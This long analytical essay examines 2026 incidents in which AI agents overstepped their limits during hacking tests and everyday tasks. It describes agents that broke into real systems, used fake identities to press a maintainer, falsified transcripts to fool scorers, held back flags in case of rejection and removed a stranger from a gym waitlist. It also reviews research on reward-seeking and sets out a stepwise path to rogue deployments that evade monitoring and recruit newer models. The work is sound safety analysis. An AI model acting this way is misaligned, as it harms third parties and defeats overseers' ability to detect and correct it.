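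The research model's case is harder to interpret. It stopped without anyone intervening, but when Anthropic replayed the run from the same point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When Anthropic then gave it a command for ending a broken task without penalty, the model gave up in every replay within four turns of finding its target gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 also broke into other systems only after it could not abort. The lack of a way out seems to have contributed a lot to both incidents, much as impossible tasks did at OpenAI. Test designers can easily provide a way out.

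Anthropic calls the four incidents serious but narrow. Its models harmed real systems over long runs, but each agent worked alone on its assigned task, and the company found no wider goals or attempts to evade oversight. It also thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. The transcripts fit this judgement fairly well. However, Anthropic is assessing its own products and had already misjudged these incidents once, so the independent investigation it has agreed with METR matters. Its judgement also leaves out what Mythos 5 did in AISI's test.

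### The UK AI Security Institute's test

In late July, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking tests. The agents' task was to break into the networks and retrieve a flag. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks that were in scope and several systems that were not. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It had not told the agents what else they could or couldn't do online.

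AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered coming back under a new identity. It also sent harmful files to real people.

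The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI found no resulting harm, but it considers that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases because avoiding it depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

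AISI concluded that the agent did all this to complete its task, which makes this a case of unauthorised means. One part came closer to a growing goal, when an agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The messages offered to work with other agents on the same challenge and explained how to reuse the accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used them. OpenAI adds that its model GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another lab's agent had left in public. Leftovers from one run thus helped later runs, even across models from competing companies, as the keys left in OpenAI's package store had done earlier that month. There is no sign that the first agent was pursuing anything beyond the flag, but what it left behind could remain usable after it no longer needed it.

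Anthropic found that its models never concealed their actions, but this holds only for its own four incidents. In AISI's test, the same model misled people about who it was and what it had done.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (about one in five). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run out of 35, and the five remaining models took none in 44 runs. But most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and some agents built on what others had left, so the runs are not independent samples of how each model behaves.

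Some prompts were also misconfigured and led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the limits of the task, which probably raised the count. These prompts can't fully explain the overstepping, because AISI saw it in some runs where agents had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

### What outside experts make of the tests

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, attributes much of this to human decisions. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. She relates the behaviour to the older problem of reward hacking. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls it "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted in a way the wisher didn't intend.

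Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, is more worried. Agents from several developers keep choosing unauthorised routes, even though the companies have multibillion-dollar incentives to prevent it. He takes this as a sign that the problem is hard to fix and not specific to one company's training.

Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to grouping the incidents together. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, while Anthropic and Meta had connected their tests to the internet by accident, and Meta's model exploited a flaw at another company. AISI had connected its tests deliberately. Martin sees a lack of monitoring as their common failure.

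Mitchell's explanation fits Opus 4.7 well, since the model was told to attack a company and attacked the wrong one. It fits the fake identities less well, because AISI never told the agent to deceive anyone and the task did not require it. Hobbhahn's argument, which relies on incidents at several developers, is also weaker than it looks, because one faulty set-up may have produced incidents at more than one company. OpenAI reports that Irregular found related incidents at other labs in the same testing environment.

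### An agent at the gym

The agents in these tests were told to hack something, but the Loss of Control Observatory, a UK government-backed project that collects users' reports, has recorded a case from everyday life. According to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), an Australian gym member was using a personal AI agent called OpenClaw, apparently to get into a popular morning class. Few people would think to tell an agent to leave other members' bookings alone. The agent removed another member from the waiting list without its user's knowledge, and the user got a place. The agent later apologised but could not restore the other person's position.

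This is another case of an agent using unauthorised means, and it was almost harmless. The agent had no reason to do anything more once its user had a place. Still, the harm was irreversible for the person who lost out, and the user could not have prevented it by watching for signs of an attack.

### METR's catalogue and its cheating rate

These cases don't show how often agents overreach. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention, and scores each for overreach and deception. Twenty-five involved both. In five, the agent's actions could have fooled the user even on closer review. None involved effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from the logs.

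The 44 cases can't show how often agents overreach, because there is no total number of tasks to compare them with. Eighteen came from METR's own tests, where staff picked the most interesting from more than 100 cheating solutions. Another 24 came from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes on new models. Companies shared the remaining two anonymously. Anthropic's large share mostly reflects how much it publishes, since a company that disclosed nothing would hardly appear. METR also warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

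The catalogue is more useful as evidence of what kinds of overreach occur. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, concludes that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached to finish the task or appear to have finished it. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power, though it thought agents inside AI companies could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment. So before the July attack, METR had seen many cases of unauthorised means and distorted goals but no clear case of a growing goal.

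METR also measured cheating on tasks that take people many hours. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, from the newsletter secureainow, reports the result as 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks, and METR presents its figure as a minimum. This percentage is a share of only the runs that appeared to succeed. If agents attempted 100 long tasks and 25 attempts passed, four of them by cheating, the cheating rate would be 16%, although only 4% of attempts ended in a successful cheat. If the tasks were harder and only ten attempts passed, the same four cheats would make the rate 40%.

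The share of successes that are fake can therefore rise as tasks get harder, even when agents cheat no more often. It also leaves out failed attempts to cheat, and METR thinks there were probably more of those in its tests. People who rely on an agent's finished work need to know this share, but it is a poor guide to how often agents try to cheat.

### Rates from tests, logs and ordinary work

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, calls it the best-aligned model the company had trained. It also warns that the model's rare misaligned actions "can be very concerning" because it is so capable. The card includes two tests of destructive actions. One uses a simulated system, and the other replays recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to see what the model would do. Both tests measure how often the model acts destructively in situations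 the testers selected, which may differ a lot from how often ordinary sessions end in damage.

The same caution applies to newer results from Anthropic's re-creation of the PyPI incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The task had no solution within its limits, so these figures describe what a model does when it can't succeed legitimately. The later models also took harmful actions only after stating, correctly in this case, that their environment was simulated.

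Anthropic found a far lower rate in its own logs. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and it found three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500. This is consistent with the 80% figure, because most of those agents presumably had a working target and little reason to look elsewhere. The conditions for an incident rarely came together, but the 80% figure shows what Mythos 5 tended to do when they did. A company that runs millions of agents will regularly encounter such rare conditions.

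*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which covers sessions from the SWE-chat dataset, comes closer to ordinary work. Severe monitor evasion, where the agent weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission, occurred in 1.9% of sessions, and severe overselling occurred in 1.8%. At that rate, a company with 1,000 sessions a week would have about 19 sessions with severe monitor evasion. The figures can't be used to rank models because each model handled a different, non-random part of the data.

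### Is overreach becoming more common?

The Loss of Control Observatory counted 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Report says 1,664 AI loss-of-control incidents recorded in 2026* (2026).

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London runs the Observatory. Three of its researchers explained the method earlier in the year in *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026). They searched the social network X for posts that mentioned AI alongside terms related to scheming, and kept those with an image or a link to a conversation. They then screened the posts, kept incidents that scored at least five out of nine, and merged duplicates. This left 698 incidents from 183,420 transcripts between October 2025 and March 2026. That is about 0.4%, but it is a poor estimate of how often agents misbehave, because the search terms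 had already selected posts about misbehaviour.

Incidents per month rose 4.9-fold over that period. Growing interest in the subject could explain part of the rise, so Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared it with the number of posts discussing scheming, which rose only 1.7-fold. Attention is therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise, but the comparison doesn't account for growth in use. If people had given agents five times as much work by March, an unchanged rate of misbehaviour would have produced about the same rise.

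The jump in July is weaker evidence that the agents changed. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, and on 30 July Anthropic disclosed its first incidents, so users had new reasons to look for such behaviour and post about it.

The total must also miss many cases. As Eastern Eye explains, someone has to notice an incident, recognise that it matters and report it on X, and most of the people who did so this year were software developers. But the total is too high as a measure of lost control, because few if any of the recorded cases left people unable to stop or correct a system. The Observatory includes behaviour that is merely related to scheming, so a single action against a user's intentions can qualify even if the agent hid nothing. Most incidents caused no significant harm.

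The Observatory also reports that a growing proportion of incidents fall into its higher severity classes because of how much deception or misalignment they involve. This is more worrying than the total number of incidents, since growth in use alone would increase mild and severe cases alike. But the proportion may also have grown because people became less inclined to post about mild cases.

Databases that rely on news reports have other gaps. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 entries from May to July, fewer than half as many as the Observatory counted in July alone. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that news-based collections favour novel or emotive stories and measurable harm such as deaths, so technical incidents often go unrecorded. Reports can also take weeks or months to enter a database, so a cluster of new entries need not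 reflect a cluster of new incidents.

Companies can search their own logs for incidents, but they have to choose to do so. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that Anthropic discovered its models' break-ins only after events at OpenAI prompted a review, and asks whether the company would notice something worse. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues more generally that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI capabilities.

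Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude then reviewed those. The company found no further cases of similar or greater severity. This is fairly strong evidence that its models had not made many other serious break-ins over the internet. But the first scan looked for signs of internet access, so it could easily have missed an agent that doctored its tests without leaving the sandbox. Anthropic's initial search had also missed a set of transcripts, including one that contained the January break-in by the early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic found that break-in in August while gathering transcripts for METR.

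## Why do agents go beyond their instructions?

Several causes could explain what the agents did in these incidents. Some come from the situation, such as an impossible task, a belief that the surrounding systems were simulated, or instructions from other agents. Others come from training, which may have made agents persistent without teaching them when to stop, or taught them to pursue high scores for their own sake. The difference matters because a company can repair a faulty test, but a motive that came from training would still be there in the model's next task.

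### Impossible tasks

An agent whose task has no legitimate solution can fail, report the fault or cheat, and usually only cheating earns a pass. If this is the main cause of overreach, agents should behave well on tasks they can solve and should stop when given a way to end the task. Much of the evidence fits. Nearly all the tasks that agents discussed on OpenAI's message board were ones that no model had ever solved, and Anthropic's research model gave up in every replay once it could end a broken task. However, AISI saw agents overstep in some runs where they had everything they needed. Impossibility also explains why an agent couldn't pass honestly, but not why it would attack a company when it could have reported the fault.

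Impossible tasks may do more damage in training than in testing. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a simple equation for how fast the average reward R rises during reinforcement learning:

dR/dt = κησ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards within a group of attempts, and κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. Suppose a model makes sixteen attempts at an impossible task. If all of them fail, they get the same reward, so σ is zero and the model learns nothing. If the model cheats on one attempt and passes, training can reinforce only that attempt.

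OpenAI found that an agent had cheated in one of OpenAI's training runs. The agent was supposed to reproduce a program, but it discovered a flaw that gave it access to the original and copied the answer into its submission. The scorer rewarded this, which made similar behaviour more likely later.

### Mistaken simulations and messages from other agents

An agent that attacks a real system because it thinks the system is simulated has made a factual mistake, so clearer evidence should correct it. In Anthropic's replays, clearer evidence did correct Claude Opus 4.7 but helped much less with Claude Mythos 5, which is partly why Anthropic refers to biased reasoning. A mistaken belief in a simulation doesn't explain the Hugging Face attack, where agents wrote that they had no permission to touch the company's systems.

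OpenAI also attributes that attack partly to agents adopting goals from one another. Messages between agents explain the attack's size better than its origin, since they let hundreds of agents join a plan that a few had worked out. A model receives another agent's message as text, just as it receives its user's request, and OpenAI concedes that its agents were not careful enough about whom they worked with. But messages do not seem to be the root cause of overreach, because most of the agents in the other incidents went beyond their limits while working alone. The agent that started the July message board was also looking for ways to cheat before any other agent had written to it.

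### Persistence without a sense of limits

Developers want agents that keep trying when a first attempt fails, and OpenAI had trained its research model to be persistent. The formal model in *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) shows how such training can go wrong. It treats training as a process that keeps the copies of an agent whose actions earn rewards and drops the others. It describes each environment by how often a given action earns a reward in a given situation, called the reward frequency.

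When people judge the billing agent's work, carrying on with the task usually earns approval, but it earns much less if it requires a colleague's password. In a sandbox where the scorer checks only whether the task is complete, carrying on has a reward frequency of 1 in every situation. The agent gets the same reward whether or not it uses the password, so this training doesn't teach it that the two situations differ.

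This explanation predicts that agents will try one route after another, overreach more the longer they work, and stop when the task is done. Mythos 5's long search for a PyPI account looks like this kind of persistence, and OpenAI's agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they had to work. But persistence alone doesn't easily explain why agents that already had the flags held them back in case a scorer rejected them.

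### Fitness-seeking and its varieties

An agent that cares about how it is scored may be fitness-seeking. Alex Mallen described the idea in *Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 essay from Redwood Research. The word "fitness" comes from biology, because training selects behaviour somewhat as evolution selects traits. Mallen starts from a chain of causes. A model's action earns a reward, so training reinforces whatever produced the action. Whatever was reinforced then influences how the model behaves once deployed, and that influence has effects on the world.

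A fitness-seeker aims at influence itself or at a close cause of it, such as reward. A schemer wants influence as a means to its later effects. A model might also have neither aim, only habits that happen to score well, such as typing in the expected answers whenever a test looks faulty.

| Variety | What it pursues | How far ahead it looks | What the billing agent might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-on-the-episode seeker | High reward on the current episode, meaning all the actions that share one reward | To the end of the episode, which is often one task but could be a whole deployment if the model sees it that way | Edit the tests, with no concern for what happens after the score |
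| Return-on-the-action seeker | Strong reinforcement of the action it is taking now | To any later rewards that count towards this action, with no concern for how other actions fare | Edit the tests, but not give up any of this action's return to help a later action |
| Deployment-influence seeker | Being the model that people choose and use | Through the current round of selection or the deployment, but not usually decades | Leave the tests alone if cheating might lead the company to withdraw it |

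The "return" on an action taken at time t is the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later rewards counting for less:

G(t) = r(t) + γr(t+1) + γ²r(t+2) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Language models usually get a single reward at the end of a task. If training gives every action full credit for that reward, the first two varieties in the table behave identically. They behave differently when training rewards actions separately. A model that optimizes only its current action may then have little incentive to cooperate with its later steps.

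Mallen gives two reasons to expect fitness-seeking. First, a single simple goal applies in every training task, so training may reinforce it more often than a habit that helps in only a few. Second, unlike a schemer, a fitness-seeker doesn't need to keep reminding itself that a high score serves some distant plan. Training never requires that reminder, so it may fade. Still, Mallen thinks it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise, and expects real models to have mixed motives, without clear boundaries between the types.

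Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* emphasises success at tasks more than reward. On this account, training models to act as agents teaches them to want to succeed at the task in front of them, to repeat the kinds of action that worked before, and to gain abilities that help them succeed in general. Repeating what worked before can lead to behaviour with no apparent purpose. GPT-5.1 silently opened a calculator and added 1 and 1 in about 5% of unrelated queries, apparently because training had somehow rewarded using the calculator. Asking what the model was trying to achieve does little to explain this. Some overreach could be a similar habit, such as looking for credentials whenever a task stalls.

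### Does more training make a model side with its scorer?

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to distinguish reward-seeking from doing what people intend. Both produce the same behaviour as long as the scorer rewards what the developers want, so the researchers changed what models believed about the scorer and watched whether their behaviour changed too.

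The researchers generated thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and training manuals, about a fictional world in which OpenAI's scorer and its leadership favor different coding styles. In one version, the scorer rewards double quotation marks and the leadership wants single ones. In the other version, the preferences are reversed. They trained one copy of a model on each version and gave both copies the same coding tasks. A model that follows its scorer should use double quotation marks much more often after training on the first version than on the second. The documents had to include the disagreement because a model that read only about what the scorer rewards might assume that users want the same thing.

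The team first tried the method on three models it had trained to please a known authority. The method identified the right authority in nearly all cases. The exception was a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the scorer on three of four tests.

They then applied it to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They used three matters of coding style and four authorities, which were the scorer, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European Union law. They trained 36 separate copies for each stage. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the scorer grew as training went on. When two of the other authorities conflicted, the results changed comparatively little, so the later models had not simply become more responsive to whatever they read.

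Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted editing tool, but could complete its task only by breaking that promise. The percentages show how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of o3 training | Believes the scorer rewards completion and leadership wants honesty | Believes the scorer rewards honesty and leadership wants completion |
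|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the scorer multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about two early in training and by almost 70 late in training. A test in which the model could falsify regulatory reports showed a similar pattern. But the late model had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so most of the difference came from the documents describing a scorer who rewards honesty. A model like this may behave well while it believes its scorer rewards good behaviour, and stop if that belief changes.

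The results have limits. On two of the four main coding tests, the increase was smaller and the evidence was mixed. The models had no safety training, so they may differ from the o3 that OpenAI released. In addition, o3 did not take part in the July attack. The method also can't distinguish a model that pursues a high score for its own sake (a fitness-seeker) from one that pursues it as a means to something else (a schemer). Finally, breaking a promise in a coding exercise doesn't show that a model would attack another company for a score.

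The effect may not be general either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on one model, but it is evidence that reinforcement learning does not always make a model side with its scorer.

Evidence from inside models points the other way. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes training tasks by how easy they are to cheat on, and that this distinction grew during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the scorer, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. So at least some of its performance depended on that representation, whether or not the model wrote about the scorer.

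### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Developers often try to remove a model's unwanted behaviours by training it on more kinds of task. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research give a reason to doubt that this will remove reward-seeking. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, and they checked it against several training pipelines. It predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computing power favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

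Suppose a developer runs 10,000 training attempts. If they are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind has 1,000 chances to earn a reward. With 1,000 kinds of task, it has only ten. A habit of working out what the scorer rewards could help in all 10,000 attempts in either case. *Physics of RL* finds a similar relationship in its toy model, where enough variety in training makes reasoning about reward dominant even if it is very rare at first. Each tenfold drop in the starting rate multiplies the variety needed by roughly the same factor, a relationship known as a power law.

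A trait's starting rate matters less than one might expect because selection compounds. If each round of training multiplied the odds of a trait by 1.02, a trait found in one attempt in 1,000 would reach half of all attempts after about 350 rounds. A trait a hundred times rarer would need only about 230 more rounds. Real training is less regular, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* found that a trait's starting rate and its advantage under the reward together predicted its spread better than the starting rate alone. Over 318 training runs, predicted and actual gains in the various parts of the reward had a correlation of 0.79.

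None of this shows that a particular company's models seek reward. Doing what the developers intended also works across environments, so varied training should favour that strategy too. The two strategies earn different rewards only on tasks where the scorer rewards something the developers didn't want, so the outcome may depend on how many such tasks training includes and how easily the model can recognise them. The framework can't determine either without data from the training run.

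### How well fitness-seeking fits the incidents

Fitness-seeking can explain why the agents in the July attack cared more about an unseen scorer than about the flags they already had. Their openness about cheating fits wanting the current reward better than wanting to be deployed. An agent that wanted people to keep using it would have had good reason to hide its cheating from OpenAI's staff as well as from the scorer.

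The agents that gave up their own chance of passing to help others are harder to explain. An agent that sought only reward on the current episode would do this only if it shared a reward with the others or had nothing to lose. That explains the volunteers that expected to fail, but not the agents that shared discoveries they couldn't use in their own tasks. Cooperation learned in training, or messages from other agents, would better explain the sharing.

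Fitness-seeking explains less outside OpenAI. Mythos 5 spent its run on PyPI trying to get the flag, with little sign that it was preoccupied with how it would be scored. The personal agent that removed a gym member from a waiting list was doing an everyday errand for its user. Persistence and a poor sense of limits explain both cases with fewer assumptions than Mallen's suggestion that a model might act as though it were still in training. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have needed several causes at once. The tasks were impossible to complete honestly, persistence kept the agents going, concern with the score gave them a target, and messages drew in many more agents.

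### OpenAI's remedies and the dispute over them

In its August report, OpenAI announced training changes that address most of these causes. Its scorers will increasingly judge how an agent did a task as well as whether it finished, and reward it for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. New training environments are meant to teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents, and to stay within their original permissions on long tasks even after finding exposed credentials. OpenAI is also adding material about unauthorised access and destructive actions to pretraining, when a model first learns from large amounts of text. It will now respond when a model's misbehaviour during reinforcement learning passes set thresholds.

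There is some evidence for both kinds of change. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), adding more documents about well-behaved AI to pretraining cut a model's misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened the effect without removing it. In the earlier example, such documents would lower the starting rate of bad behaviour, which might only delay its spread if cheating is still rewarded. The new scorers should reduce the reward for cheating. In the training runs behind the *Beam Model Technical Report*, changes to the reward suppressed misbehaviour by about as much as the report's method predicted.

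The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's steps are useful but mostly treat symptoms. Developers will always miss some impossible tasks and loopholes, so a model that looks for loopholes will keep finding them. Mowshowitz sees the model's attempt to cheat as the failure, even if a patch stopped it. Penalties could also make matters worse by teaching a model to cheat only when it won't get caught.

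In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) share the worry that penalising the cheats an automated monitor detects can train a model to favour cheats the monitor misses. Their alternative, GRAFT, directs what the model learns from detected cheats into a separate set of parameters and deletes that set after training. GRAFT also prevented some cheats that the monitor could not detect, but so far they have tested it only on small models with simple monitors.

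The o3 experiment strengthens Mowshowitz's objection. Its late model mostly kept its promise when it believed that the scorer rewarded honesty. A reward-seeker trained with OpenAI's new scorers might likewise learn to stop safely on broken tasks. It would then earn the same rewards as a model that sincerely respected its limits, so training could not favor the sincere model. Mallen adds that if a company keeps retraining until it sees no more reward-seeking, it might end up with a model that wants to be deployed and therefore behaves well whenever it might be found out.

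OpenAI acknowledges that future incidents may differ from this one, and says it is prioritising general methods that also work on unfamiliar forms of misalignment. One candidate is to reward broad traits, such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, in realistic situations. OpenAI researchers found that this improved behaviour on many tests beyond the training tasks. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on one small open model but got much weaker results on others. They suspect their training data was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

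A more practical reply is that if models learned to seek reward because cheating was rewarded, rewarding it less removes part of the cause, even if it does not undo what a model has already learned. An agent that stops at a broken task also does no damage there, whatever its reason for stopping. Mowshowitz prefers Anthropic's approach of training a model's general character, but Anthropic's record doesn't settle which approach is better, since Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's test. A better test would be to repeat the o3 experiment on OpenAI's retrained models. If they stopped safely only when they believed that the scorer rewarded stopping, they would still be motivated by reward.

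## How could overreach grow into loss of control?

An agent that only pursues a high score has no obvious reason to take over the company that runs it, but Ajeya Cotra argues that overreach could still lead there in steps, the early ones resembling what OpenAI's agents did in July. She published the argument in late August 2026, after working on the Hugging Face investigation, and explained it at length in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra*. She describes five steps. First, agents set up a rogue deployment inside an AI company and keep it running. Second, they weaken the systems that could expose it. Third, they draw in newer and more capable models. Fourth, as the company hands more of its work to AI, the agents gain influence over that work, including the development of later models. Fifth, governments and armed forces have by then come to depend on the company's systems, which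 puts hard power within the agents' reach.

People would lose control well before the last link. A company that can't remove agents from its own machines, or can do so only by shutting down most of its work, has lost control of them even if no government is involved. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes this year's incidents as the first real cases of "bounded" loss of control. That seems too strong for the July attack, because its known losses were far below $1.4 billion and people were able to end it.

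### Do agents have motives that could grow?

In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport rejects the idea that agents plot together. He describes an agent as just a simple loop around a language model, and says the original goal is likely to become garbled after thousands of rounds. The model's written reasoning may have little to do with how it produced its answer, and may echo science fiction from its training data. Newport blames the companies that connect these loops to powerful tools and let them run unsupervised.

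Newport first described the July swarm as a few programs that divided up their own work. A correction on 1 September said that OpenAI had launched hundreds of separate programs. One reader defended describing the agents in terms of goals because doing so leads to testable predictions. For example, if the agents hadn't expected anyone to check how they got their answers, they probably wouldn't have done much of what they did.

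The agents' conduct supports that reader's view. They had working flags for days while they built tools to defeat a check that did not exist, which is hard to explain if their reasoning had nothing to do with their actions. The garbled goal Newport describes is also one way overreach can grow, because Cotra's chain requires agents to keep working towards something people don't want, whether or not the agents have minds.

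### A rogue deployment that begins as help with the task

Each of OpenAI's agents had a budget that limited how long it could work, and the agents thought about their budgets constantly. An agent that could start new agents would escape that limit. In the first rogue deployment Cotra imagines, such an agent launches others just to help the original group cheat on ExploitGym. The new agents would have their own message boards and no budget to protect, so they could work more freely, and their aims might drift.

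This requires agents to care about something beyond their own runs, to have the access needed to start other agents, and to find computing power they can use without anyone noticing. The July agents showed some interest in what happened beyond their own runs. A few set up automatic messages to report on the scorer after their runs had ended, when the reports could help only other agents. Greenblatt also describes an agent reasoning that general capabilities might be useful to its peers.

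It is less certain that the agents had the necessary access. Cotra believes they lacked the permissions between 7 and 13 July but may have had them on 19 July, when, according to Axios, agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud. She describes no case in which they launched a group of their own. She infers that if one agent had found an easy way to do so, it would have posted the method and others would have used it. She is unsure whether agents could already keep such a group hidden, but thinks it quite likely that they could within six months unless security improves dramatically.

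It is not clear why the new agents would do the job, as Alex Mallen points out in Redwood Research's essay *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026). An agent that believes nobody is monitoring it will probably also believe that nobody will train it on what it does. If it wants reward, it has nothing to gain by helping. Mallen suggests that the agent launching the deployment could plan around this, or that the new agents might help out of habit.

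There is also some evidence that reward-seeking stays within the task. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) cites a study that found no general self-preservation in reward-seeking models and no pursuit of reward beyond the current episode. It also cites trials in which Denison and colleagues gave models the chance to tamper with their own reward. The models did so in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%) and tried to hide it in seven. But the July agents had impossible tasks, days to work and hundreds of collaborators, so low rates under other conditions offer limited reassurance about them.

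CyberScoop reports that OpenAI had trained the main model to work with other agents, so the agents' teamwork is weaker evidence of ambition than it would otherwise be. Still, a habit of helping other agents could be enough to make them take part in a rogue deployment.

### From fooling a scorer to deceiving people

Once a rogue deployment exists, even an unambitious agent may have a reason to protect it. In Mallen's view, the agent faces two possible futures. Either people eventually discover the deployment, or the agents prevent discovery until people can no longer correct them. An agent that has already defied the company to create the deployment may find it natural to continue the cover-up, and it can now plan without anyone reading its reasoning.

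To weaken detection, agents must know what is monitoring them, gain access to it, and set out to deceive people. In July they often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, though usually only the check blocking their next step. The credentials they took at OpenAI included some for the monitoring tool that, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, had raised the alert in June. They would have needed to do much more than take those credentials to disable the tool.

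There is much less evidence that agents try to deceive people. The July agents barely thought about people. According to Cotra, those that gained high-level access on 19 July acted so conspicuously that OpenAI's security staff soon noticed. A scorer is also easier to deceive than a person because it applies the same procedure each time, so agents can probe it repeatedly. A suspicious person can consult other records or switch off the machines.

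Cotra considers the agents' lack of interest in people one of the most comforting facts about the incident, but suspects it was an accident of the situation. The agents got the idea of a transcript check from a research paper. She thinks that if the paper had described human reviewers, which METR uses, the agents would probably have started an equally ambitious project to fool those reviewers. The same models give relationship advice, so they can reason about people well enough. Testing this would require rerunning the experiment with different instructions, but the main model is no longer available.

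Evidence from other incidents is mixed. The attacker that rejected an email as social engineering may have had a firmer rule against manipulating people than against hacking. But the Mythos 5 agent with the fake identities in AISI's test moved from attacking machines to deceiving people, although its target was an outsider and the deception served its task. None of these incidents shows scheming, such as an agent hiding from its own developers for months.

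People could also lose track of what agents are doing even if the agents aren't trying to deceive them. The July agents falsified transcripts to fool a scorer, but investigators later relied on those same transcripts. If the agents had falsified them better, they would have unintentionally misled the investigators too.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* argues that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. That is plausible for agents that wrote openly about cheating, but it is weaker evidence that the safeguards would catch agents that had learned what triggers them.

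### Drawing in newer models

A rogue deployment that kept using the same model would fall behind as the company trained better ones. Cotra suggests that the rogue agents could avoid this by telling a new model how to join them, or by tampering with its training data to make it loyal from the start. Recruiting the new model would require its agreement, and tampering with the data would require access to the training process.

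Work has already passed from one model to another, including on 19 July through keys left in OpenAI's package store. Cotra, drawing on OpenAI's account, adds that the later agents also found the old message board and finished a project the first group had started, replacing a test's target with an easier one. Greenblatt's team noticed later agents signing messages, as the earlier group had.

None of these incidents shows agents deliberately shaping a successor's training. In the closest case, which was accidental, the research model's training overlapped with the earlier message boards and may have rewarded the model for using them.

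The later agents found material that helped with their own aims, but a newer model would also need some reason to serve an older group's aims. A model that wanted reward might do better by reporting the group. OpenAI also plans to train its models not to follow unauthorised instructions from other agents, which should make them harder to recruit.

However, investigators found no agent that told a person about the July attack, so it gives little reason to rely on agents to report each other. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Cotra, suggests that copies of one model with similar prompts tend to reach the same decision. If so, a company can't assume that a few copies in a large group will refuse to go along. A rogue group could also fail to recruit any copies of a new model if that model's training made refusal the usual response. Patel thinks an independently developed model might be more likely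 to report the others.

### Gaining sway as companies hand over work

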